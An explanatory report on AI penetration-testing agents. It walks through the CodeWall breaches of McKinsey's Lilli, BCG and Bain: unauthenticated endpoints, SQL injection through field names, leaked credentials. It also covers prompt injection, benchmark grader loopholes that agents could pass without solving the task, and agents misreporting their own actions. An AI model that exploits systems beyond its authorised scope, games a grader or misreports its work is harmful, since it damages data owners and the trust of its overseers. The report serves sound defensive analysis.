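# AI agents that find security flaws in deployed applications: evidence, dual use and defence

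## Scanners, agents and the parts of a deployed AI application

A web application is a program that runs on an organisation's servers and that people use through a browser, such as a shop, a bank's customer pages or an internal chat assistant. The browser sends requests to the server, which answers them. Each address at which the application accepts requests is an endpoint. Anyone who can reach an endpoint can send it something its developers did not expect, and the answer sometimes exposes a security flaw. Owners have long looked for such flaws with vulnerability scanners, programs that check a system automatically, traditionally by sending fixed tests and matching the responses against known patterns. They also pay for penetration tests, authorised attempts to break into a system to find its flaws.

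Since 2023, researchers and companies have also built testers out of language models. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, where it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on the subject, including two from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. The ability to find flaws is dual use, meaning that it can serve to protect or to harm, because an owner and an intruder look for the same flaws in much the same way.

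### How a conventional scanner works

A scan has two main phases, called crawling and auditing in the documentation for PortSwigger's commercial product *Burp Scanner*. While crawling, the scanner follows links, submits forms and logs in where necessary to map the application. It then audits what it has mapped. According to PortSwigger's *Auditing* page, the scanner identifies the "insertion points" in each request, which are pieces of data that the server might process, such as a search term, a cookie or a form field. It puts test input into them one at a time and examines the responses. This is a black-box test, meaning the scanner has access to the running application but not to its source code.

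Scanners often identify flaws by looking for known patterns, or signatures. For example, a scanner reports a possible flaw if a reply contains the wording of a known database error. Jaswal and Baghel (2026), in *AWE*, a paper about an agent they built, point out that harmless behaviour sometimes resembles a signature and sets off a false alarm, while a flaw that appears only after several steps may match no signature. Somebody then has to sort the alarms by hand, which *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes as the most costly stage of managing vulnerabilities and the hardest to automate.

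A scanner also cannot test a page it never reaches. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a three-page site: an index, a login page and a page that opens only after login. Once the visitor logs in, the index gains a link to the third page. A scanner that treats the site as a fixed set of pages may test the index only before login and miss the new link. Almost any request can change an application's state in this way, including adding an item to a shopping cart. The paper's remedy is to repeat an identical request. If the response differs, something in between must have changed the state.

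Commercial scanners have since closed part of this gap. Burp Scanner, for instance, retraces the path to a page when it needs a fresh session, and returns to its last checkpoint if the application logs it out. But session handling cannot supply knowledge of what the application is for. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) identifies the remaining difficulty as flaws that depend on an application's own workflows and access rules. For example, if a junior clerk's account can open the payroll report, the server returns a well-formed page with no error. Detecting the flaw requires knowing that clerks should not see payroll.

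### How an agent tests an application

The earliest systems only gave advice. PentestGPT, one of the first, suggested what to try next, and a person ran the commands and typed the results back in. He et al. attribute the change since then to tools, feedback and memory, which let the model issue commands itself, read their output and keep track of a long job. In *WebMaze*, Zeng, Luo and Li (2026) examined six publicly available systems and found the same cycle in all of them. The system reads a page or a response, chooses an action based on what it has already tried, records the outcome and repeats.

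In an invented example of the loop, an agent tests a staff expenses site whose owner has given it two test accounts. The agent logs in and maps the pages and endpoints. It notices that the address of each expense claim ends in a number, and hypothesizes that the server may look up the number without checking whose claim it is. To test this, it uses one account to request a claim that the other account filed. The server returns an error.

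A fixed rule would probably stop at this error and report nothing. But the error could mean that the session had expired, that the request lacked a required field, or that the server had refused access. Only a refusal counts against the hypothesis, because the other two errors mean that it was not tested. A language model can often tell these cases apart from the wording of the error, correct the request and try again. If the server then returns the claim, the agent still has to confirm that it has found a flaw, for example by checking that the site does not show all claims to all staff by design.

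Some products record this reasoning. In CodeWall's *Hypotheses*, a documentation page for its commercial testing agent, each hypothesis has a testable statement, an expected severity, a confidence from 0 to 100%, a rationale and a set of proposed checks. The agent ranks its hypotheses, runs the checks and marks each hypothesis as verified, rejected, not tested or in error. CodeWall, which sells the agent, says this gives fewer false positives and deeper coverage than scanners that run generic tests, but the page offers no measurements.

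How much a system really adapts is in principle measurable. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose the ratio

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

where P is the sequence of actions the system took and O the sequence of things it observed. H(P) is the uncertainty in the plan (how much it varies from run to run) and I(P; O) is the part of that uncertainty which the observations explain. A pipeline that always runs the same three tools in the same order has no uncertainty to explain, and by convention scores 0, however clever the model inside it. A system whose every choice follows from what it has seen scores 1. The result depends heavily on what counts as an action, though. Count single requests instead of tools, and a plain crawler also scores close to 1, since the links it follows depend entirely on the pages it has fetched. So the ratio separates fixed plans from responsive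 ones, but it does not register whether the response involved any understanding of the page.

Memory is the weak point of a long test, because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Noumi and colleagues describe a run of their own platform in which the final report contradicted evidence recorded three phases earlier and described files the platform had never opened. If a window holds 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and standing instructions take up 12,000, then 188,000 remain for the test. If each phase adds 28,000 tokens of raw output, the window overflows during the seventh phase. The usual remedy is to give each phase to a short-lived agent that passes on only a summary. With summaries of 1,500 tokens, the same window holds about nineteen times as many phases, but it no longer contains whatever the summaries leave out.

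Scanners are still useful alongside agents. PortSwigger now sells an agent, Burp AT, that can run the company's scanner as one of its tools. Writing for PortSwigger in *From capable AI models to trusted security testing*, Hughes (2026) expects scanning to keep providing breadth and repeatability while agents take on more of the work that used to need an expert. The company has an interest in that forecast, but the division of labour is plausible because a language model is a slow and expensive way to send the same thousand tests to every page.

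### SQL injection

Many applications keep their data in a database and query it in a language named SQL. SQL injection is a flaw that lets text sent by a user run as part of a database command. It arises when a developer builds the command by joining pieces of text. Here is a library catalogue that looks up books by author, written in the unsafe way and then in the safe way:

```
Joined:    "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '" + name + "'"
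Separate:  "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?"    with name passed as a value
```

The two versions behave identically when a reader types Woolf. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalogue entry for this flaw, uses the surname O'Reilly to show how they differ. In the joined version, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database takes O as the author, tries to parse the rest of the surname as part of the command, and fails with an error. The reader was not attacking the application, but the database still treated part of the input as a command. Someone who writes that part deliberately may be able to change what the command does. MITRE lists the possible results as reading, altering or deleting data, logging in as another user and, on some systems, running commands on the server.

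In the separate version, the database receives the finished command first and the name afterwards, so it treats whatever the reader types as a name. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends this as the first line of defence in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The method protects values, but not the names of tables and columns or the direction of a sort, and GitHub also warns developers about this limit in *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022). Where those have to vary, OWASP advises that the program choose them from a fixed list in its own code. CodeWall says its agent found roughly this kind of weakness in Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey.

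A fixed test works well for finding simple SQL injection flaws. According to MITRE, attackers in 2008 compromised a large number of web servers with a single unchanging string. Agents are more useful where the application filters its input in an unusual way, or where the only clue is an error message. MITRE warns developers that error messages revealing a query's structure help attackers refine their attempts, and an agent can likewise use them to revise its next test.

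### Missing authentication and broken object-level authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may do. An endpoint with missing authentication responds to anyone who finds its address. This can happen on a site that requires a password everywhere else, because a developer may add an endpoint outside the shared code that performs the check.

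Broken object-level authorisation is a subtler flaw: the application may know who is asking, but it returns a record without checking that this person may see it. *API 01:2023*, a short guide to the flaw, gives the example of a service that keeps each shop's financial information at an address containing the shop's identifier. The owner of one shop can enter another shop's identifier and see its figures. Older texts call the flaw insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), it once had its own category in OWASP's list of web risks, before OWASP merged it into the wider category of broken access control.

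That wider category ranks first in the current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), while injection has fallen from third to fifth. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. The ranking draws on data from over 2.8 million applications, but OWASP acknowledges that the data largely reflect what the industry can test for automatically. Scanners have difficulty recognising object-level flaws, so these are probably more common than the list suggests. They are also a natural target for agents. Jaswal and Baghel's system looks for them by comparing what different accounts can reach, which requires valid logins and some idea of what each account should be able to see.

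### The parts of an internal AI platform

An AI assistant that a company runs for its staff is mostly a web application. When an employee asks what the firm agreed with a supplier last year, the web interface, a chat page in the browser, sends the question to an endpoint, where the server should check who is asking. The server then fetches the conversation so far from a database, along with the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Next it searches a document store, a collection of company files searchable by topic, for passages that look relevant. The server sends all of this to the model as one long text.

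The model may answer at once or call a tool, such as a lookup in the contracts system. If it calls a tool, the server runs the lookup and feeds the result back to the model. The answer then appears on the chat page, and the server saves it in the database with the rest of the conversation.

The prompt layer of a deployed AI application consists of the system prompts, model settings and retrieved documents that shape the model's answers, along with the places that store them. The tool layer consists of the functions, databases and outside services that the model can call, along with their permissions.

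A company can store the prompt layer with ordinary data, which has consequences for every flaw described above. D'Angelo explains them in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, an article on a security vendor's blog. If prompts and retrieval settings are rows in a database, anyone who can write to that database can change how the assistant behaves without releasing new software. A missing permission check can bring one employee's history into another's answer. Neither problem requires tricking the model, which works as usual but with altered instructions or the wrong documents.

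*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes what each part of an agent takes on trust: the model trusts the system prompt, the memory trusts what a search retrieves, and the tool layer trusts what a function returns. The model has no independent way to notice when that trust is misplaced. In principle, the developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, the operator's should outrank the user's, and text from outside should come last, but Chu finds that most systems in practice treat outside text as if it had authority. Prompt injection exploits this: material that the model reads, such as a web page or a supplier's letter, contains an instruction, and the model wrongly follows it. Prompt injection and SQL injection both come from mixing data with commands, but they are different flaws. Developers can prevent SQL injection by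 passing the value separately from the command, while prompt injection so far has no remedy as clean.

### Finding, confirming and exploiting

Published accounts of agents use "found" loosely, but it matters whether an agent found, confirmed or exploited a flaw. Finding a flaw means having reason to suspect it, confirming it means producing evidence that it is real, and exploiting it means using it to obtain or change something. Some tools build this distinction into their design. The manual of the open-source scanner w3af, *Basic steps and phases*, sorts the scanner's main components into crawl, audit and attack. For the flaws described above, the stages are roughly as follows.

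| Flaw | Finding | Confirming | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | An ordinary apostrophe brings back a database error | A harmless change to the input alters the query's result as predicted | Reading or changing data through the altered query |
| Missing authentication | The documentation lists an endpoint and mentions no login | A request without a login gets an answer that should need one | Collecting or changing data through the endpoint |
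| Broken object-level authorisation | Record numbers appear in addresses | One test account opens a dummy record that belongs to another | Collecting other people's records |

The middle column already contains part of an attack. A harmless bug might have caused the database error, and ruling that out means making the database do something, however trivial, that its developer did not intend. PortSwigger grades its scanner's active checks by how intrusive they are. The light ones send small changes that the application is unlikely to treat as hostile. The most intrusive "attempt to confirm" that someone could exploit a critical flaw such as SQL injection, and the company warns that they may cause permanent data loss on live systems.

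Skipping confirmation also creates work, because someone has to check every unconfirmed suspicion. Jaswal and Baghel's agent therefore reports only what it can support with concrete evidence, which may be a visible effect, a telling difference between two responses, or extracted data. Extracting data is hard to distinguish from exploitation, so a careful tester reads only one record, and uses a dummy record rather than a customer's. The tester also stays within the scope, which is the set of systems and actions the owner has permitted.

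An agent's own account of where it stopped is weak evidence. Hughes warns that models can describe their actions inaccurately, and argues that software outside the model has to record the requests. The stopping point matters even more on an AI platform. Suppose an agent suspects that it can edit the table that holds the system prompts. Editing a prompt would confirm this, but it would also immediately change the model's instructions for every employee who uses the assistant. On a live system, the tester would do better to report that the database account has permission to write to the table, and leave the conclusive test to the owner or run it on a copy of the system.

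## The McKinsey Lilli case and its sequels: what was reported and what was shown

On 9 March 2026, the start-up CodeWall reported that its agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI assistant that McKinsey launched in 2023 for a staff of more than 43,000. The report, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, appeared on CodeWall's blog under the name of the company's founder, Paul Price. McKinsey confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and fixed it. Almost everything else known about the case, including how much data was exposed and how much of the work the agent did by itself, comes from CodeWall, which sells the agent.

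### CodeWall's account

According to CodeWall, the agent started on 28 February with a domain name and no login. It found publicly accessible documentation for Lilli's API, which listed over 200 endpoints. Of these, 22 required no authentication, and one of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database.

That endpoint accepted data as JSON, a format that pairs each value with a field name, such as "Woolf" with "author" in a library catalogue. CodeWall says that Lilli's developers passed the values to the database separately from the command, as OWASP recommends, but inserted the field names into the command itself. Whoever sends a request chooses the field names as well as the values, so a sender could use the field names to alter the command.

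The agent flagged possible SQL injection when the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. It then ran 15 iterations, with each error revealing a little more about the query, until real data came back. CodeWall calls these iterations "blind", a term for injection in which the application does not display the query's results and the tester has to infer them from indirect signs. Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent had full read and write access to the production database, the live one that staff were using. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the run cost $20 in tokens.

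CodeWall documented 27 findings. One was broken object-level authorisation, which the agent combined with the SQL injection to read individual employees' search histories. The headline figures describe what was in or behind the database: 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall also counted 95 configurations, including system prompts, across 12 model types, and 3.68 million passages from the document store that Lilli searches. The system prompts were stored in the same database, so an intruder with write access could have changed Lilli's instructions.

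These numbers are at least plausible in size. D'Angelo notes that McKinsey has publicly reported more than 500,000 Lilli prompts a month. At that rate, the roughly 31 months between launch and the test would have produced about 15.5 million prompts, or 31 million messages if each answer counts as one. CodeWall's figure is 50% higher than 31 million, which heavier use in later months could explain. The 57,000 accounts exceed the number of employees, but a commenter in the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* pointed out that former staff would account for the difference.

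CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's chief information security officer asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its findings a week later.

### What McKinsey confirmed

In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability in Lilli, and that it had confirmed and fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

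McKinsey's statement confirms that the flaw existed, which matters because few people had heard of CodeWall and some readers doubted the whole story. The firm said it found "no evidence" that client information had been accessed, but that finding is only as informative as the logs the investigators had. It did not mention employees' accounts, their search histories or the system prompts, and it neither accepted nor disputed any of CodeWall's figures. McKinsey credited "a security researcher" with the discovery, so its statement does not confirm that an agent made it.

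Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, the post is slightly more credible, because McKinsey had a chance to remove gross errors. But McKinsey may have corrected only what it most objected to.

The sharpest factual dispute is over whether the agent reached 728,000 files or only their names. National Technology News' *McKinsey AI hack exposes flaws in software*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that the agent reached chat messages, accounts and the names of documents. SmarterX's *An AI Agent Broke Into McKinsey's Internal Platform in Under Two Hours* adds that the newspaper got this from a source close to McKinsey, who said that the files themselves were stored separately. CodeWall's account is compatible with that, since it said that the file names "alone were sensitive" and came with a direct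 download address for anyone who knew where to look, but not that the agent had opened a file. Unless someone shows that those addresses worked, it is safer to assume that the agent reached only the file names.

### Reachable, read and copied

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) wrote the most careful public critique, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*. He considers the vulnerability credible and the attack route technically sound. His main objection is that CodeWall's post conflates the data the agent could have reached, the data it accessed and the data it copied out. CodeWall mostly reports what was within reach, while McKinsey reports what its investigators could see had been accessed, so both accounts could be true.

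The published cost of $20 gives a rough idea of how much the agent can have read. At $1 per million tokens, a low price for a capable model at the time, $20 buys 20 million tokens, which is less than half a token for each of the 46.5 million messages, even if the agent did no other work. A tool could have saved the messages in bulk without passing them through the model, but CodeWall says it kept access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and establish their scope, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. The 46.5 million figure is most likely a row count, which a database can provide without returning any of the messages.

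The agent did read some real records. CodeWall describes the first employee identifier appearing and says that the agent read search histories. Reading is also closer to copying for an agent than for a person looking at a screen, because whatever the agent reads leaves the server, enters the model's context and may remain in logs. CodeWall does not say which model it used or what happened to the records.

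| Data | Reachable, according to CodeWall | Read | Copied in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | CodeWall does not say how many, if any | No public evidence |
| Files | 728,000 | Names; no report of an opened file | No public evidence |
| User accounts | 57,000 | At least one employee identifier | No public evidence |
| Search histories | No figure | Some, according to CodeWall | No public evidence |
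| Prompts and model settings | 95 configurations | Probably some, since CodeWall describes what they contained | No public evidence |

CodeWall says that the injection "wasn't read-only" and that Lilli's prompts were in the same database, and it describes what an attacker could have done to them. The vulnerable endpoint saved search queries, so its database account must have been able to write to at least one table. CodeWall reports no test edit, which was the right restraint on a live system. The claim that an attacker could have changed the prompts therefore rests on CodeWall's reading of the account's permissions, which it has not published.

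Retellings often leave out much of this, and CodeWall has sometimes contributed to the problem. The teaser for the Lilli post on CodeWall's index page, *Research & News* (2026), reads "What it extracted was worse than we expected", which is hard to reconcile with a claim of minimal access. SmarterX writes that the agent "extracted" 46.5 million messages. It also refers to "95 writable system prompts", although CodeWall counted 95 configurations and said only that the prompts were in a database the agent could write to. Wharton's commentary *Developments in Accountable AI* repeats the figures as established fact.

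Claims in McKinsey's favour also became more certain as they were repeated. McKinsey said that it found no evidence of access, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) says that "no client data was compromised". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* is more cautious, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout. It lists only one report, CodeWall's post. When the same figures appear in several places, they usually come from a single source.

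### What outsiders cannot check

D'Angelo, chief technology officer of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, largely agrees with Kiledjian. CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs the agent sent, so outsiders can recognise the type of flaw but cannot verify each step or row count. D'Angelo considers the flaw plausible and points to a recent official record of a comparable one in Payload CMS, a publishing system.

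Withholding the inputs is defensible, since other applications may have the same flaw. But Kiledjian also objects that CodeWall published no screenshots, no hashes and no evidence of what the database account was allowed to do. Hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, would have let McKinsey confirm which records CodeWall held without CodeWall publishing the records. CodeWall may well have given McKinsey better evidence in private, since McKinsey asked for it, but neither company has released any.

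Outsiders therefore cannot assess how fast the agent worked. Kiledjian doubts that an agent could gain full read and write access in two hours and 15 iterations, because blind injection normally extracts data in small pieces. The objection seems only partly right. CodeWall counts the 15 iterations up to the return of the first real data, which is much easier than reading a whole database, and Kiledjian himself accepts that detailed error messages would have sped up the attack. The larger problem is that CodeWall does not say when it started timing, or whether the successful run was the agent's first against Lilli.

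The claim of autonomy is even harder to verify. CodeWall says there was no human in the loop, and SmarterX quotes Price calling the process "fully autonomous from researching the target, analyzing, attacking, and reporting". But Price also told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies and "a few other parameters", so a person had at least set the criteria. A timestamped log of the agent's requests and any messages from its operators would show how autonomously it acted after that, but CodeWall has published only fragments of the agent's reasoning.

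How the post was written adds to the doubt. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter identifying himself as CodeWall's founder said that he had written the introduction and summary, and that a language model had written most of the factual content from the agent's findings. Hughes warns that models can misreport their own actions, so someone needed to check the text against the record. McKinsey's proofreading, if it went as Price says, is the only outside check that anyone has mentioned.

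CodeWall also claims that its agent found a flaw that ordinary tools had missed. CodeWall ran ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, against Lilli without finding the flaw, and Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed it for more than two years. Kiledjian thinks they probably would miss such a flaw, because most tools and testers focus on values and don't test field names. But CodeWall doesn't give its settings for the ZAP run, and a scanner's results depend heavily on whether someone has configured it with the right endpoints.

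The two-year figure may also be misleading. An anonymous Hacker News commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that, at least a year earlier, staff could use Lilli only through the company's private network and with a company login. This is weak evidence, but if it is correct, the flaw had been exposed to the internet for a much shorter time than it had existed, and fewer outsiders had had a chance to find it.

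### BCG

CodeWall later reported similar findings at McKinsey's two closest rivals. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, published on 31 March 2026, concerns a data and AI portal at Boston Consulting Group. The agent again found public documentation, this time listing 372 endpoints. One of them accepted database queries from anyone and returned the results. The agent did not need SQL injection because the endpoint was built to run queries. Its developers had apparently meant it for analysts and left out authentication.

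The headline figure was 3.17 trillion rows, or 131.2 terabytes. CodeWall described most of it as commercially licensed data about workforces, pay and consumer spending. CodeWall found the endpoint on 12 March and notified BCG the same day. Copying 131.2 terabytes in 24 hours would require a sustained 1.5 gigabytes per second, so this figure too must refer to data that was reachable rather than copied.

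The row count is also a poor measure of harm. The categories that CodeWall itemises add up to about 236 billion rows, or about 7% of the total, and one person can account for many rows because the records of people joining and leaving companies include monthly snapshots going back years. CodeWall says that the account behind the endpoint could write to the data as well as read it, but, as with Lilli, it reports no edits.

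BCG fixed the problem on 14 March, when CodeWall sent its full evidence. CodeWall says that it shared several drafts of the post with BCG and took in the firm's feedback, and that BCG declined to provide a comment for it. (BCG's permission for such a test is doubtful in one respect, since BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* forbid access to third parties' data.)

BCG's response is available only at second hand. Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports BCG as saying that it fixed the issue within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. Rankiteo's page should be treated with some caution because its data fields date the disclosure to October 2023. If it reports BCG's position correctly, that position conflicts with CodeWall's account. CodeWall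 says the data included the real names of BCG employees, their sign-in logs, and the identities of 399 data specialists matched to the client cases they were working on, which would be neither anonymised nor public. CodeWall has not published a redacted sample of these records, and BCG has not publicly addressed them in any account available so far.

### Bain

CodeWall published the third report, *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, on 13 April. It concerns Pyxis, a platform with an AI chatbot that answers questions about consumer spending. The agent found a working username and password in a code file that the site sends to every visitor's browser, and logged in within 18 minutes. CodeWall concedes that any scanner could have flagged the exposed credentials. The agent then found a SQL injection flaw in an endpoint and, according to CodeWall, gained read and write access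 across 11 databases.

CodeWall counted 159 billion rows of pseudonymised consumer transactions and 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, some of them by staff of Bain's clients. It also reports finding tens of thousands of stored login tokens that would have let an intruder pose as Bain employees. Anyone with a valid login could read the 18,621-character system prompt.

The evidence that someone read private content is better for Bain than for Lilli. CodeWall published a screenshot of the dashboard and three client questions with the names blacked out, including one about how many customers a company had lost to a competitor. Outsiders can't trace the questions to the people who wrote them, but Bain could, and it could easily have denied a fabricated quotation.

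AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports that Bain brought in outside specialists and resolved the issue quickly, but disagreed with CodeWall about what kind of platform Pyxis was and how large the problem had been. Rankiteo adds that Bain described Pyxis as separate from its core client systems and holding no proprietary data. That fits a 2019 press release in which Bain presented Pyxis as a way to study what consumers buy and how they pay, for use in assessing companies. Even without client files, though, such a platform could hold clients' questions, and someone who read a food company's questions about a particular rival could infer something about its plans.

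According to its own timeline, CodeWall found the flaws at Bain on 12 March but first contacted the firm on 17 March, a five-day delay it does not explain. It contacted McKinsey the day after finding the flaws there, and BCG on the day of discovery.

### What the three cases have in common

| | McKinsey | BCG | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | An endpoint without authentication, then SQL injection through field names | An endpoint that ran database queries without authentication | Login details in public web code, then SQL injection |
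| Largest figure claimed | 46.5 million chat messages | 3.17 trillion rows | 159 billion rows |
| First notice to fix | 1 day | 2 days | 2 days |
| The firm's position on extent | No evidence of access to client information | Only anonymised, public data (second-hand) | Disputes CodeWall's description and the scale (second-hand) |

All three platforms let people query a very large store of data, and CodeWall says that the database account behind each one could write as well as read. The agent did not have to trick a language model in any of the three cases. D'Angelo described the Lilli case as an ordinary application-security failure that happened to reach an AI system, and that description fits the other two as well.

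None of the flaws belonged to a new type, and some cases are better evidence of what agents can do than others. A patient person or a well-configured scanner could have found an endpoint that runs anyone's queries, or a password in a public file. The agent's advantage there was that it would go through hundreds of addresses, which a person would find tedious. Lilli is the more interesting case, because the agent had to recognise that an unusual error message was significant and then revise its attempts based on each reply. If CodeWall's account of those 15 iterations is accurate, they are an example of the adaptive testing that distinguishes an agent from a scanner, but CodeWall has published hardly any evidence for this part of the story.

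### What a vendor's successes can show

CodeWall had an obvious commercial reason to publish. All three posts end with an invitation to prospective customers, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack "doubles as a calling card". The publicity seems to have worked, since SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*, from October 2026, cites the three consultancies as demonstrations of the product.

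The consultancies, by contrast, had reason to play down the exposure, since clients trust them with secrets and increasingly pay them for advice on AI. Both sides agree that the firms' platforms had security flaws, that CodeWall told the firms about them, and that the firms fixed them within days. This agreement is strong evidence because the two sides had opposing interests. Each side has a motive to slant its account of how much was exposed, and neither has published enough evidence to establish the extent.

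If CodeWall's account of what its agent did at McKinsey is accurate, this one case is enough to show that by early 2026 an agent could find and confirm a serious flaw in a large company's live application. The flaw itself is not in question, but CodeWall is the only source for how independently the agent worked.

The posts don't show how often an agent would succeed. CodeWall headed the closing part of its Bain post "Three for Three". Assume, generously, that the three firms were a fair sample of large companies and that CodeWall tried no others. An agent that succeeded against only 37% of such companies would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding against all three (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Even under these assumptions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little over a third to nearly 100%.

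These terms are too generous, however, because CodeWall may have published only its successes. Price told The Stack that the model had been asked for "a range" of organisations, and CodeWall has not said whether the agent tried any of the others. By June 2026 its index listed four posts, the fourth about a recruitment start-up, and all four describe successes. A company that sells penetration tests has little reason to publicise tests that find nothing, and neither do the organisations it tests. The posts therefore don't show how many attempts the agent made or how often it failed.

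The trio of McKinsey, BCG and Bain has this problem too, because CodeWall did not announce the series beforehand. If it had, a missing firm would have been conspicuous, since the big three consultancies form a natural set. CodeWall's timelines put the discoveries at both BCG and Bain on 12 March, almost three weeks before the BCG post appeared. If the agent had failed at Bain, CodeWall could have published the other two posts separately and never mentioned a set.

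Failures within a successful run also go unreported. CodeWall documented 27 findings at McKinsey but does not say how many suspicions the agent dropped, or how many it reported that were wrong. CodeWall could probably supply part of this, since its product records what became of each hypothesis. A buyer would want those counts, because a tool that raises five false alarms for each real flaw is worth much more than one that raises five hundred.

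The same gap affects the $20 figure, which is the price of one run that worked. If one run in ten finds a flaw of this kind, each flaw costs about $200 in tokens, and if one in a thousand does, each costs about $20,000. CodeWall's posts are consistent with either figure.

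## Laboratory tests of agents on web applications

Researchers who test an agent in a laboratory count its failures as well as its successes, which CodeWall does not do in its posts. The researchers also know which flaw each application contains, so they can check whether the agent found it.

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published some of the earliest counts of how many web application flaws agents could exploit. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 flaws planted in test websites, with five attempts at each. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, a similar agent exploited 13 of 15 real flaws, many of them in web software, when given each flaw's public description. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. The descriptions removed most of the search, so the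 87% success rate is weak evidence that the agent could have found the flaws by itself.

### How a test is built

Fang later co-wrote *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger test. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The researchers took 40 entries from May and June 2024, all rated "critical" in severity and found in free, open-source web applications. They installed each vulnerable version in containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like small servers. To prove that each task was solvable, they reproduced a working exploit for every flaw, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw.

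The agent receives the application's address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. A separate program, the grader, monitors the application and records a success if any of the eight occurs, regardless of what the agent reports. To detect tampering, for instance, it checks whether a database table's checksum has changed. The agent receives no information about the flaw in the "zero-day" setting and the flaw's public description in the "one-day" setting.

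Graders have bugs too. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, describe three in CVE-Bench:

- For one kind of SQL injection, the grader searched the database's log for a telltale command, which could appear there without ever having run. An audit estimated that this could overstate performance by 32.5%.
- In another task, the agent had to make the application contact a certain server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Once the auditors blocked this, the best score over five attempts fell from about 22.5% to 12.5%.
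- In tasks built on the publishing system WordPress, the grader could take its "before" snapshot while WordPress was still setting up its database, and then credit the agent with WordPress's own changes.

Version 2.0 of the test fixed the first two faults, and Fan and colleagues repaired the third for their own experiments.

### Current scores on CVE-Bench

Fan and colleagues also collected the published results, some of which are in the table below. They warn that the rows are not strictly comparable because the agents and rules differ.

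| Date | System | Flaw description given? | Solved on one attempt | Solved within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best agents in the original paper | No | 8% | 10% |
| March 2025 | Best agents in the original paper | Yes | 7% | 12.5% |
| January 2026 | PenForge, a research agent | Not stated | 20.5% | 30% |
| February 2026 | AXE, a research agent | Not stated | 25% | 30% |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | No | 90% | Not reported |

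The 90% score covers only the 34 of 40 tasks that OpenAI ran. Even if the model had failed the other six, it would have scored about 77%. OpenAI also used version 1.0, which predates the repairs to the grader. These faults are much too small to explain a rise from 8% to 90% in eleven months.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, again reports slightly better results, in tests without source code or descriptions. It adds that the company's security experts consider these flaws "relatively straightforward". By September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had dropped CVE-Bench as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. OpenAI now uses four other public benchmarks, which cover browser engines, operating-system kernels and compiled programs. The card therefore gives no web-application score for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI rates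 the model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level.

Less capable models score far lower. Fan and colleagues ran a simple agent on the repaired version of the test, using four Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agent solved between 13% and 18% of the tasks with one attempt at each and no descriptions. The gap between 18% and 90% reflects differences in the model, the software around it and the version of the test, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

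Descriptions also helped these agents much less than they had helped Fang's, raising the range only to 16–26%. In the original paper, they made almost no difference. A description is most useful to an agent that can exploit a flaw but would not have found it. An agent that cannot exploit the flaw gains little from knowing where it is, and one that already solves 90% of the tasks has little room to improve.

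### Planted flaws in small web challenges

Other tests use applications written specifically for testing. The security company XBOW published 104 web challenges. Each has a planted flaw and a hidden string of text, called a flag, that an agent can obtain only by exploiting the flaw. XBOW has kept the official solutions private so that models cannot learn them in training.

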